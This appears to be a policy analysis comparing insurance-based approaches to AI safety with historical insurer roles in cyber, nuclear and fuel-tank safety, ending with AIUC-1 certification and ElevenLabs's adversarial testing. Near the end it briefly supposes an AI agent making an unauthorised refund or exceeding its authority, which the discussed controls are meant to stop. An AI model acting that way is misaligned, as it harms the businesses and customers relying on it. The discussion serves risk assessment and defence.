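AIUC sells the parts of this system together. Companies can ignore a voluntary standard without penalty, and an auditor may lose little by passing an unsafe product. But an insurer that relies on the audit has to pay if the product causes a covered loss. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, argues on similar grounds for compulsory liability insurance instead of government-licensed private verifiers. Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune that top-down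 regulation is "hard to get right", but he also rejected leaving safety to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

But Microsoft could make its copyright promise without an insurer, so customers' demand for insurance gives insurers little power over the largest companies. Customers also ask for protection against their own losses, and have much less reason to demand it for strangers who might die in a pandemic.

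AIUC would gain from almost any expansion of AI insurance, because it develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers would need. According to VentureBeat, its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Kvist previously led product work at Anthropic. If AIUC assessed Anthropic, it would be judging a company to which it has financial and personal ties. Trout's narrow mandate would send the premiums to a new insurer instead of AIUC, although that insurer might buy AIUC's services. *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, which Dawson and Wahl wrote for Armilla, another AI insurance start-up, also argues for using insurance to enforce safety. It cites researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, who see private insurance as an alternative way to govern AI.

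Since July 2026, AIUC's supporters have had a plan that connects the everyday insurance market to the mutual. It is set out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Trout led with co-authors at insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it. The paper says companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers cooperate on incident data, standards and risk models. It says ordinary insurers should, for now, exclude losses they can't insure, such as a failure at one model provider that hits many customers at once.

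One proposal suggests other arrangements for the most extreme risks, including a mutual insurer for frontier developers, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also push developers to adopt tougher safety standards.

### A certificate that insurers enforce

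In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) calls insurance the "primary enforcement engine" for AI safety. The paper proposes a digital licence for each use of an AI system, such as a diagnostic model in a particular hospital. Assessors would score each use from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on outsiders, human control and the quality of its records. The use would get a certificate only if every score reached a threshold, so good records could not make up for a missing shutdown control.

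Saparning wants insurers to refuse to cover operators without a certificate, starting in 2026–2027 with hospitals, power grids, ports, self-driving vehicles and financial clearing systems. Regulators would write the thresholds into law from 2027 to 2029. Insurers could therefore enforce the system before the state did, but the state would eventually set the required level of safety. Saparning says the scheme does not replace statutes.

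Saparning defines the risk score as the likelihood and severity of harm but proposes approving systems with high scores, so the scale would have to be reversed. No trials have shown that the scores predict losses, and an insurer needs to know that before it sets a premium. The paper also describes control of the certificates as a source of lasting profit, because every major AI deployment would have to pass through one scoring system. Whoever ran the system would gain from making it compulsory, even if it did little for safety.

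### Making rivals pay for each other's disasters

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a way to make developers watch one another without first requiring them to buy insurance. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. American states already have similar arrangements for insurers, in which surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that has failed.

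In the example of the $50 billion disaster, an uninsured developer with $5 billion in assets would leave its rivals with a $45 billion bill. The $100 million safety measure would save the developer only $25 million a year, but it would save the rivals $225 million. With four equal rivals, each would save about $56 million, so none would gain by covering the developer's $75 million shortfall alone, but two or more could gain by sharing it. The rivals could also refuse to cooperate with the developer until it took the measure.

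Friedman expects developers to negotiate safety agreements, commission outside audits, share research and perhaps form a mutual insurer. The mutual could offer basic cover to members that met minimum standards and more to those that took extra precautions. Agreements between competitors can violate antitrust law, so he suggests that the statute include an exemption.

His formula for sharing the bill could undermine part of this plan. He wants riskier companies to pay more, and suggests measuring risk by a company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Adding a safeguard does not reduce any of these, so a developer that added one would still pay the same share. The formula would need to include a measure of safety practices, checked by someone independent.

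Under Friedman's simplest rule, rivals start paying only after the developer has exhausted its own ability to pay, which preserves the developer's incentive to be careful. But bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or leave a dangerous model with less careful owners. Friedman therefore considers setting a fixed dollar threshold or letting an official decide when rivals should pay. The developer might have to repay its rivals over time, to limit moral hazard.

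The scheme can only share damages that a court awards, so if courts rarely hold AI developers liable, rivals have little reason to watch each other. Damage on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which Friedman puts at $16 trillion for the United States, could also exceed what the whole industry can pay.

### What would be left to the state?

| Proposal | Who must buy cover? | For which harms? | Up to what limit? | From whom? | What does the state do? |
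|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style scheme (2024) | Frontier developers | Catastrophes and near misses | No figure for the policy; damages capped, perhaps near $200 billion | Pooled insurers or a mutual | Sets liability, compels cover, continues to regulate and may reinsure |
| Broad mandate (2025) | Many developers and users of AI models | Many kinds, but insurers may exclude catastrophes | About $100 million | Almost any insurer, including captives | Compels cover |
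| Narrow mandate (2025) | A few frontier developers | Catastrophes named in law | About $2 billion or more | A highly rated mutual or joint underwriting association | Names the harms, compels cover and can force insurers to provide it |
| AI mutual (January 2026) | Nobody at first | Catastrophes | No figure | A mutual that developers own | Permits the mutual and can compel cover if it fails |
| AIUC's model | Nobody, but customers may insist | Mainly commercial losses from AI products | Depends on the policy | Insurers that use safety standards and audits | Clarifies liability |
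| Deployment certificates (2026) | Operators in high-risk sectors | Harm from a particular use of AI | No figure | Insurers that demand a certificate | Sets thresholds and later makes them law |
| Shared residual liability (2025) | Nobody; rivals owe the unpaid damages | Catastrophes | All damages beyond the responsible company's means, or above another trigger | Rivals, who may form a mutual | Imposes the liability and divides the bill |

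AIUC's commercial market and the voluntary mutual come closest to replacing direct regulation, because they need no new safety statute. They still need courts that hold AI companies liable. Developers can also decline to take part in either one, and the richest can most easily afford to.

Trout's narrow mandate relies on the state to reach those developers. Legislators would decide which companies must insure, against what and for how much. The insurer would then decide what testing, security and staff training to require. These requirements would replace an agency's technical rulebook, but the power to enforce them would still come from public law.

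In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes a larger financial role for the state. Frontier developers would have to carry private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federally backed reinsurance would cover extreme losses. Trout would instead expose a private insurer to the first billions in losses from a catastrophe, so that it has a strong motive to prevent one.

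The advocates also want government to supply information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that the government require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system.

Trout accepts that successful private regulation could discourage government from building its own expertise. He answers that the threat of public intervention can keep private regulators strict, and that insurers can try out safety rules which government later makes compulsory. But that threat is credible only if government has enough expertise to notice when an insurer is failing and to take over its work. Government may lack that expertise if it leaves all the technical judgement to a mutual.

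## What happened in other industries where insurers were relied on for safety?

The case for leaving AI safety to insurers rests largely on their record in other industries. Trout credits them with helping to make American cars, workplaces and nuclear plants safer. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90 percent over the twentieth century, and workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers clearly liable for accidents. But governments were also licensing drivers, building better roads and inspecting factories during those years, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from insurers.

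To find that out, researchers need a comparison, such as between similar companies with and without insurance, or between the same companies before and after their cover changed. Cyber insurance and nuclear power offer no clean comparison of this kind, but underground fuel tanks do.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers a company's losses from hacking and data theft. It began as protection against lawsuits. In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, and many of those people sued. Insurers started selling policies that paid the legal bills and settlements. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which a breach cost the average company $1.07 million in legal expenses and only $170,000 for notifying the victims.

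In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss what was holding back the cyber insurance market. Officials wanted the market to grow because they thought it would improve security, as fire insurance had encouraged smoke detectors and sprinklers. They expected insurers to learn from their claims which security tools worked, then require those tools or cut premiums for companies that used them. Insurers could also revise their requirements at each annual renewal, while a single federal regulation might take many years. Supporters of AI insurance now make almost the same argument.

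The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff find that it did little for security, partly because insurers lacked data. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but few other attacks, and they kept the rest quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods in response to new defences, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Insurers did not foresee the wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, when criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment, and they raised premiums steeply to make up for it.

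Insurers also struggled to tell well-protected customers from badly protected ones. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company might truthfully answer that it encrypts its data and uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), but have set up the encryption badly or forgotten to turn on the second check for some old accounts. A technical inspection could catch such mistakes, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and customers resisted intrusive checks, and an insurer that insisted on them risked losing business to one that didn't.

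Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Two retailers of the same size would pay about the same, even if one had spent far more on security. In the economic model, a premium like this gives a company no reward for taking care.

Cyber insurers' interest in paying less undermined their supposed role as regulators by making it harder to learn from claims which defences worked. After a breach, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation, and that lawyer may not want anyone to write down what went wrong, because the victims could use the record in court. Trout acknowledges that some lawyers have even stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company. The company then doesn't learn how the attackers got in, and the insurer doesn't learn which safeguards failed.

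The federal government mostly waited, and Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the roundtable. Schwarcz and Wolff think reporting could have started about twenty years earlier if officials had not assumed that insurers would collect the data.

### What Schwarcz and Wolff conclude about AI

Schwarcz and Wolff infer from this record that liability and insurance will have limited effects on AI companies, and that only rules set in advance are likely to change much about how these companies test, audit and protect their systems. They expect the same obstacles to recur, often in a worse form, because most AI incidents go unreported, few insurers employ people who can assess an AI system, and experts disagree about which safeguards work.

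But they also cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those had no access controls on their AI systems. If companies still lack safeguards this basic, even an insurer with little expertise could do some good by asking for them.

Schwarcz and Wolff's conclusion also depends on a comparison between insurers and regulators that can't be made from the cyber record. Insurers fell short of expectations, but most American companies had no security regulator to compare them with. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that a public agency would face many of the same difficulties in choosing safeguards. Their argument is most convincing on reporting, because government, unlike an insurer, can compel every company to disclose incidents. It is less convincing on detailed technical rules, which an agency could get wrong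 for the same reasons insurers did.

### Trout's defence of cyber insurers

Trout answers with insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40–60 percent, and a ratio above 90 percent suggests they charged too little or had more claims than expected. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, yet the cyber insurance industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4 percent, lower than before. A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums. Even among the specialist insurers with the most complex policies, only about 5 percent paid out more than they collected in 2015–2017, and those usually recovered within two years.

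The 2017 loss ratio for cyber policies can't show that cyber insurers had priced the NotPetya attack correctly. One of the largest claims from the attack, for $1.4 billion, came from the drug company Merck under its property policies, so the ratio would exclude it.

Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when criminals took advantage of employees suddenly working from home on systems that their companies had not prepared. Loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels, which supports his explanation. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, and pandemic remote work can't explain the claims from 2019. The pandemic more likely worsened a problem that insurers had already missed.

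Life insurers, who had long included epidemics in their models, came through the Covid-19 pandemic fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income took heavy losses, partly because many wrongly believed that their policies excluded pandemics. Trout concludes that insurers are good at pricing dangers they have considered, even with little data, and bad at pricing those they haven't. If he is right, it would be important for insurers to work through possible AI catastrophes before they sell cover.

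A good loss ratio shows that insurers charged enough to cover their claims, not that their customers became safer. If cyberattacks double and insurers double their premiums, the ratio stays the same while the harm doubles. Trout concedes that aggregate loss ratios reveal little about how accurately insurers price each customer, and that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes help keep cyber insurance profitable.

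He argues that even crude pricing can reduce harm, because a company that grows pays a higher premium. A developer that deployed its AI more widely would pay more, which might slow the race between companies. But the premium would have to be large. Half a percent of revenue, the most OpenAI would pay for a $2 billion policy, seems unlikely to slow a company competing for a market that Trout thinks could be worth trillions.

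Trout has better evidence that insurers have improved their methods. He reports that cyber insurers now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. The large cloud companies, which already hold much of the information, help them do this. Insurers have also come to agree on which controls to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Requiring a control can improve security even if having it doesn't lower the premium, because a company without it can't get a policy.

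Still, Trout doesn't show that insured companies suffer fewer breaches than they would have without insurance. Software suppliers and large customers were also pressing companies to use multi-factor authentication, so some would have adopted it anyway. Scanning can find an unpatched server but can't easily show whether staff will act on a warning. Neither side in this dispute has produced the most useful evidence, which would be breach rates for similar companies with and without insurance, or for the same companies before and after an insurer imposed a new control.

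Trout and his critics largely agree about the lawyers who suppress findings. He thinks only legislation can fix the problem, through disclosure duties and clearer liability. He points to breach-notification laws, which made incidents harder to hide and so gave insurers and companies more reason to prevent them. Some of what private oversight achieved in cyber insurance therefore depended on legislation.

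### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants unless they could insure against a catastrophe. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, the Act was meant to encourage private companies to enter the industry and to ensure that accident victims were compensated. It directed claims towards the plant's operator, required the operator to carry insurance and promised public money for losses above the insured amount. Trout modelled his 2024 AI insurance scheme on this law.

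Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), to provide the liability cover that nuclear operators must buy. ANI has no competitor for this cover, so it can demand improvements without losing customers. Its engineers regularly inspect plants and share their reports and recommendations with the operators.

ANI also gives each site an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings tend to agree with NRC reports and with a mostly confidential safety index kept by the industry's own inspection body. ANI's engineers therefore seem able to tell better plants from worse ones, unless they partly rely on the NRC's judgement. But this agreement doesn't show whether any operator made its plant safer to avoid the surcharge.

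Earlier premiums varied mostly for reasons other than safety. In 1981, owners paid between $273,000 and $750,000 a year per reactor for $160 million of liability cover. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a study for the NRC, attributed the variation mainly to the reactor's size, the number of people living nearby and the value of local property. These are reasonable measures of how much damage an accident could do, but an owner can't change them by training its operators better. Cyber insurers did much the same when they priced by revenue.

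In March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By 1981, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) had paid or settled about $28 million in liability claims and set aside another $50 million. All its other liability claims from reactors had cost less than $350,000 in total. ANI also had to pay about $300 million for damage to the plant.

The accident was minor, however, for the insurance companies behind the pool. Chernick and colleagues calculated that one accident in 1980 could have cost the pool at most $460 million, and reinsurers abroad would have paid half. The other half equalled about 4 percent of a year's profits for the American members they looked at, and much less than 1 percent of their net worth. Most members hardly mentioned Three Mile Island in their annual reports and often wrote more about hurricanes.

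ANI inspected nuclear plants even though no single accident could have ruined its members. This fits poorly with Trout's argument that insurers try hardest to prevent claims that threaten their survival, and it offers little support for the idea that fear of a huge loss would motivate an AI insurer. ANI may have inspected them because its staff insured only nuclear risks and had a monopoly, two features that Trout wants to reproduce for AI.

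The low limits protected insurers but left other people exposed. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that the Price-Anderson system had far too little money for a serious accident and that many victims would receive too little or nothing. Part of the money would come from premiums that reactor owners paid only after an accident, an arrangement they called an illusion of coverage. Adjusted for inflation, ANI's maximum cover is still not much higher than in 1957.

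### How insurance gave the industry's inspectors more power

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread good practices. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), requires its members to join INPO. NEIL was created to pay for replacement electricity when an accident shut a reactor for more than six months. In 1981, it could charge members up to five times their annual premium after a large loss, so one utility's carelessness could cost all the others money.

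INPO once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed. According to Trout, who draws on a history of the organisation, the managers had not acted on INPO's warnings, so INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC. Few private overseers have had that much power over senior management, and Trout understandably wants something similar for AI. But the NRC could order the plant to close, so the board was under pressure from a public regulator as well as from its peers.

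### Did insurers know the odds better than the government?

Trout writes that insurers were pricing nuclear risk remarkably accurately at least as early as the 1970s. By his account, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while the latest government report put the rate at 1 in 20,000. Both numbers are genuine, but they come from different years and refer to different events.

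Chernick and colleagues worked out the 1 in 400 figure from the premiums; no insurer announced it. The average owner paid $380,000 a year for liability cover, and about 30 percent of that went on expenses, which left $266,000 for claims. They assumed that a major accident would cost the pool $73–93 million. On those figures, ANI would break even if each reactor had a major accident about once every 275 to 350 years.

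Chernick and colleagues did a similar calculation for property insurance, adjusted for interest and refunds, and settled on odds of about 1 in 400, with extreme estimates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750. If insurers charged extra because they were unsure of the odds, they may have thought accidents less likely than this, but the researchers could not tell whether insurers had added such a charge.

The timing matters even more, because the premiums were from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then, America's larger water-cooled reactors had run for a total of 416 reactor-years, with one accident that put a reactor permanently out of use. Anyone could have divided one accident by 416 reactor-years to get roughly 1 in 400.

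The evidence from before the accident is weaker. Chernick and colleagues mention a 1973 estimate of 1 in 1,700, also derived from ANI's prices, but they rejected the method behind it. If the estimate is roughly right, insurers were already more cautious than government engineers would be two years later, but about four times more optimistic than Trout's figure suggests.

The government's number comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, traced thousands of ways that pumps, valves, pipes and operators could fail and leave a reactor without cooling. They estimated the chance of each failure sequence, then added up the chances of those that would melt the core. They expected most meltdowns to do less than $1 million of property damage outside the plant, so many would not have produced a large liability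 claim. Other events might have produced one without a meltdown.

For these reasons, Chernick and colleagues warned that the two figures were not strictly comparable. But the difference in definition doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if every meltdown had cost ANI the full $160 million, a rate of 1 in 20,000 would have justified a premium of only about $12,700 a year, and owners were paying thirty times as much.

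The government's figure was probably much too low. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, American water-cooled reactors would have had less than a 3 percent chance of even one meltdown in the 517 reactor-years they had run by early 1981. Rasmussen's team had only about 200 reactor-years of experience to check its work against, and no meltdown had occurred in that time. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 400, there was a 60 percent chance of seeing none. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since acknowledged that the data were limited and that the study's summary sounded too certain.

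After Three Mile Island, government estimates of the severe accident rate rose quickly. A report circulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) used that accident and two near misses to estimate a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. INPO replied that this was thirty times too high. Correspondence held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1983) explains part of the difference. INPO added the reactor-years up to 1982 but left out the near misses from 1979 to 1982, which automatically lowered the rate. It also gave credit for safety improvements made since the accident, which was more reasonable.

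| Source of the estimate | Event | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| ANI's prices in 1973, as cited by Chernick and colleagues | Large insured accident | 1 in 1,700 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Record of larger reactors to early 1981 | Accident that permanently closed a reactor | 1 in 416 |
| Premiums in 1981, from Chernick and colleagues | Large insured accident | About 1 in 400 |
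| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1982 | Severe core damage | Between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 |
| INPO, 1982 | Severe core damage | Between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 6,700 |

By 1982, a government estimate was in line with the insurers' premiums, while the industry's own inspectors at INPO were far more optimistic. The same could happen with a mutual run by AI developers, whose experts would know the technology best but would also have reasons to think it safe.

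### Who made American reactors safer?

To show that insurers had been more accurate, Trout cites *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, a memo by the NRC's executive director (Taylor, 1992). Taylor didn't compare the insurers' figure with the government's, and he warned that his estimates of the absolute risk were very uncertain. But the memo is useful because NRC staff tried to explain in it why the risk had fallen since the 1970s.

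The staff gave much of the credit to rules that the NRC imposed after Three Mile Island. For example, the NRC required improvements to the backup systems for pumping cooling water, which made those systems 5 to 100 times more reliable. It also required new emergency procedures and better training on simulators. The staff also credited the industry. In 1985, utilities aimed for no more than three unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor. INPO studied the causes and recommended changes, and by 1990 the average was about 1.6.

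Taylor wrote that the shares of the improvement due to the NRC, INPO and individual utilities "cannot be measured". He didn't mention insurers. The NRC had an obvious interest in praising its own rules, so this omission doesn't prove that insurers contributed nothing. But it makes it hard to accept Trout's statement that critical safety incidents fell more than tenfold "in no small part thanks to insurers".

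Every commercial reactor had both a federal licence and insurance, so there is no group of insured but unregulated reactors to study. Licensing also made the insurers' work easier, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already rejected designs and operators it considered unsafe before American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) set a premium. ANI only had to rank the plants that met the minimum standard. Without a licensing agency, an AI insurer would have to set a minimum standard itself and persuade developers to accept it.

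### Underground fuel tanks

Fuel stations keep petrol in underground tanks, which can leak into the groundwater. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required most American owners to show that they can pay for a clean-up. Many owners are small businesses that would struggle to do so, and many states set up public funds to pay on their behalf. These funds rarely charged more for riskier tanks, so an owner had little financial reason to replace an old one before it leaked.

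In the 1990s, Michigan ended its fund, and owners there had to turn to private insurers, which did charge according to risk. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), by the economists Yin, Kunreuther and White, followed individual fuel stations over 14 years and compared Michigan with places where public funds continued. Tanks were improving across the country as new federal standards took effect, so without this comparison the economists might have credited insurers with improvements that would have happened anyway.

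A study of Michigan's switch to private insurance for tanks found that it reduced the number of leaks by more than 20 percent. Over eight years, this prevented more than 3,000 leaks and saved over $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental damage, or roughly $130,000 per leak. Insurers did this by giving owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. This fits Shavell's expectation that insurers are better at assessing equipment than behaviour, because a tank's age and construction are easy to check.

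The study is the best evidence in these three cases that insurers can reduce harm, but it compares insurers with a public fund that mostly ignored risk. It doesn't compare insured owners with uninsured ones, who would have paid for clean-up themselves, so it can't show whether insurance has a net regulatory effect. It also doesn't compare insurers with a well-run inspectorate. A state fund that charged more for old tanks might have achieved much the same result.

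Federal tank standards also applied throughout, so private insurers were adding to public rules, as they were with nuclear power. In this case, though, the researchers could isolate part of what the insurers added.

### How AI differs from these industries

An insurer can learn about the risks of a fuel tank from many thousands of similar tanks, and tanks change slowly. Only a few companies build frontier AI, and they replace their models within months. Trout argues that AI has one advantage over nuclear power, because testers can attack a working AI system at little expense to see how it fails, while nobody could melt down a reactor to learn how likely a meltdown was. Such tests can show that a dangerous failure is possible, but they are much less informative about how often it would happen in ordinary use and what it would cost, which an insurer also needs to know.

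Fuel tanks mostly leak one at a time, so an insurer can collect premiums from many owners to pay for the few that leak. A fault in one widely used AI model could harm thousands of the insurer's customers on the same day. Cyber insurers face a similar danger because many companies depend on Windows and Amazon's cloud services. Many responded by limiting how much cover they sold and by excluding some attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure. Insurers are already seeking to exclude AI damage from corporate policies too. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of these requests, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. Nuclear operators, in contrast, had to be insured, and Congress made that possible by promising to cover the largest losses.

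Liability is also clearer when a reactor or a tank fails. The Price-Anderson Act directs claims to the plant's operator, and a tank's owner normally has to clean up a leak regardless of fault. After an AI accident, the developer, the company using the model and the person who gave it instructions may blame one another. AI insurers would then have the same reason as cyber insurers to keep findings out of the record.

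Nuclear utilities also found it easier to cooperate than AI developers would. Most utilities had a local monopoly when they founded INPO, so one could describe its mistakes to another without losing customers. Regulators usually let them recover their costs, including insurance, through electricity prices. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an honest account of a safety failure might reveal how a model works. An AI mutual insurer would need such accounts from companies that have much more to lose by sharing them than the utilities did.

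INPO could also take its warnings to an agency with the power to close a plant. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million. Under a law like that, a reckless developer expelled by a mutual insurer could keep operating without insurance.

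## Who learns faster and knows more about AI risk, insurers or regulators?

AIUC can revise AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, every three months. The European Union took about three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, and it has since postponed some of the main rules to 2027 and 2028. Private overseers can change their requirements faster, but it is less clear that they learn more about which requirements work. Both insurers and governments depend heavily on information that only AI developers have.

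### Renewals, revisions and the EU's delays

If an insurer responds to a new attack by adding a condition to its policies, and its customers' yearly renewals are spread evenly, the condition takes effect for the average customer six months later.

AIUC-1 can change sooner, because AIUC may update the standard each quarter, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from ElevenLabs, an AI voice company that AIUC has certified. AIUC also reruns its technical tests on certified agents each quarter, but it audits their controls in full only once a year. A new test can therefore reach an agent within about three months, while a new control may take up to a year.

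The AI Act has moved much more slowly. Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021, and the EU published the final version in July 2024. In 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

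The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and several member states had not yet named the bodies that would enforce the Act, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Without a postponement, companies would have had to obey the high-risk rules from August 2026, before the technical standards existed.

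The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses until December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The European Commission proposed the change in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 19 November 2025. According to *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a summary by the law firm Garrigues, national governments gave their final approval on 29 June 2026, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

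The postponement became law in about eight months, so EU legislators can act fairly quickly when they agree. The technical detail took longer. CEN and CENELEC, which missed those deadlines, are private associations whose members have to agree across many countries. AIUC can move faster partly because one company decides what goes into its standard.

Extra time doesn't necessarily produce better rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only give the EU more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, a problem that later deadlines don't solve.

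The high-risk rules are also a poor measure of how quickly the EU deals with frontier developers. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Parliament and national governments added one during negotiations, and it has applied since August 2025. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for formal standards for these models. It refers companies to a code of practice instead, which should be easier to revise but gives them less legal assurance that they are complying. Governments can move faster with powers they already have, as the United States did when it used export controls against two Anthropic models in 2026.

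### Does a quick revision show quick learning?

Some revisions only tidy up a standard. In early 2026, for example, AIUC merged its requirement for transparency reports into one on transparency policy, and its requirement to document approvals of system changes into one on accountability. AIUC details both changes in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

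AIUC makes other revisions in response to new research or new kinds of attack. This is an advantage because it can add a test before an attack has cost anyone money. But discovering an attack doesn't show which defence will reduce losses. To learn that, an insurer has to compare the losses of customers with and without the defence.

An insurer needs many customers to tell whether a safeguard reduces claims. Suppose 1 in 100 companies with AI agents makes a serious claim each year, and a new safeguard halves that rate. An insurer with 1,000 customers who use the safeguard and 1,000 who don't would expect five claims from the first group and ten from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need roughly 2,400 customers in each group to distinguish the safeguard's effect from chance in a typical year. Three months would be too short even with groups of that size,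 because they would produce only about three claims and six.

By the time the insurer had its answer, many customers would be using different AI models. AIUC lists new model versions, tools and permissions among the changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent. An insurer can combine results from several years only if the newer agents fail in much the same ways as the older ones.

Claims also leave out near misses. If an AI agent tries to pay a $50,000 refund and a spending cap stops it, nobody loses money or files a claim, although the event is good evidence that the cap works. AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage financial institutions to classify incidents and near misses in a common way. Each record would include what failed, how long the institution took to notice and which control limited the loss. Insurers could learn a lot from these records, but they would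 need other companies or governments to help create them.

The EU can't yet claim to have learned more than insurers about AI risk. Its rules for high-risk AI systems have not started to apply, so there is no evidence of whether they reduce harm.

### What AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy cover

ElevenLabs (2026) announced on 11 February that it was the first company with an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy for AI voice agents. Businesses use more than three million of its agents for work such as customer support, sales and scheduling.

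The insurance covers financial losses from hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as true) and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. Buyers choose the three to five risks that matter most to them. A licensed insurer, not AIUC, pays the claims, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. AIUC can therefore learn from losses only if insurers share their claims data. ElevenLabs named no insurer, policy limit, exclusion or price in its announcement.

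The insurance depends on certification. AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Limebear counts 130 controls that companies can use to meet them, half of them optional. Auditors accredited by AIUC check the controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews the results and issues the certificate. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, and the certificate lasts 12 months.

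AIUC gives the example of an agent that tries to make an unauthorised refund. Under the standard, the company should let the agent use only approved tools, cap its transactions and record what it does. At least every three months, an outside tester should try to make the agent exceed its authority.

AIUC's standard, however, makes it optional to require human approval for sensitive payments or to let users pause or redirect the agent while it is working. The company's plans for serious failures should still include steps such as freezing the system. AIUC went further than its standard's compulsory requirements when it advised the Financial Stability Board that staff at financial institutions should be able to pause an agent and should test that this works.

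ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. It did not publish how many they passed. If an agent passed all 417 tests in one category, an insurer could be 95 percent confident only that it would fail fewer than about 1 in 140 similar tests. If the failure rate were that high, 100,000 similar attempts in a year would lead to about 700 failures.

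Most callers are not trying to trick the agent, so it probably fails much less often in ordinary use than in adversarial tests. But an insurer needs to know the failure rate in ordinary use and how much each failure would cost, and adversarial tests measure neither. They are more useful for finding weaknesses that the company can fix before a customer runs into them.

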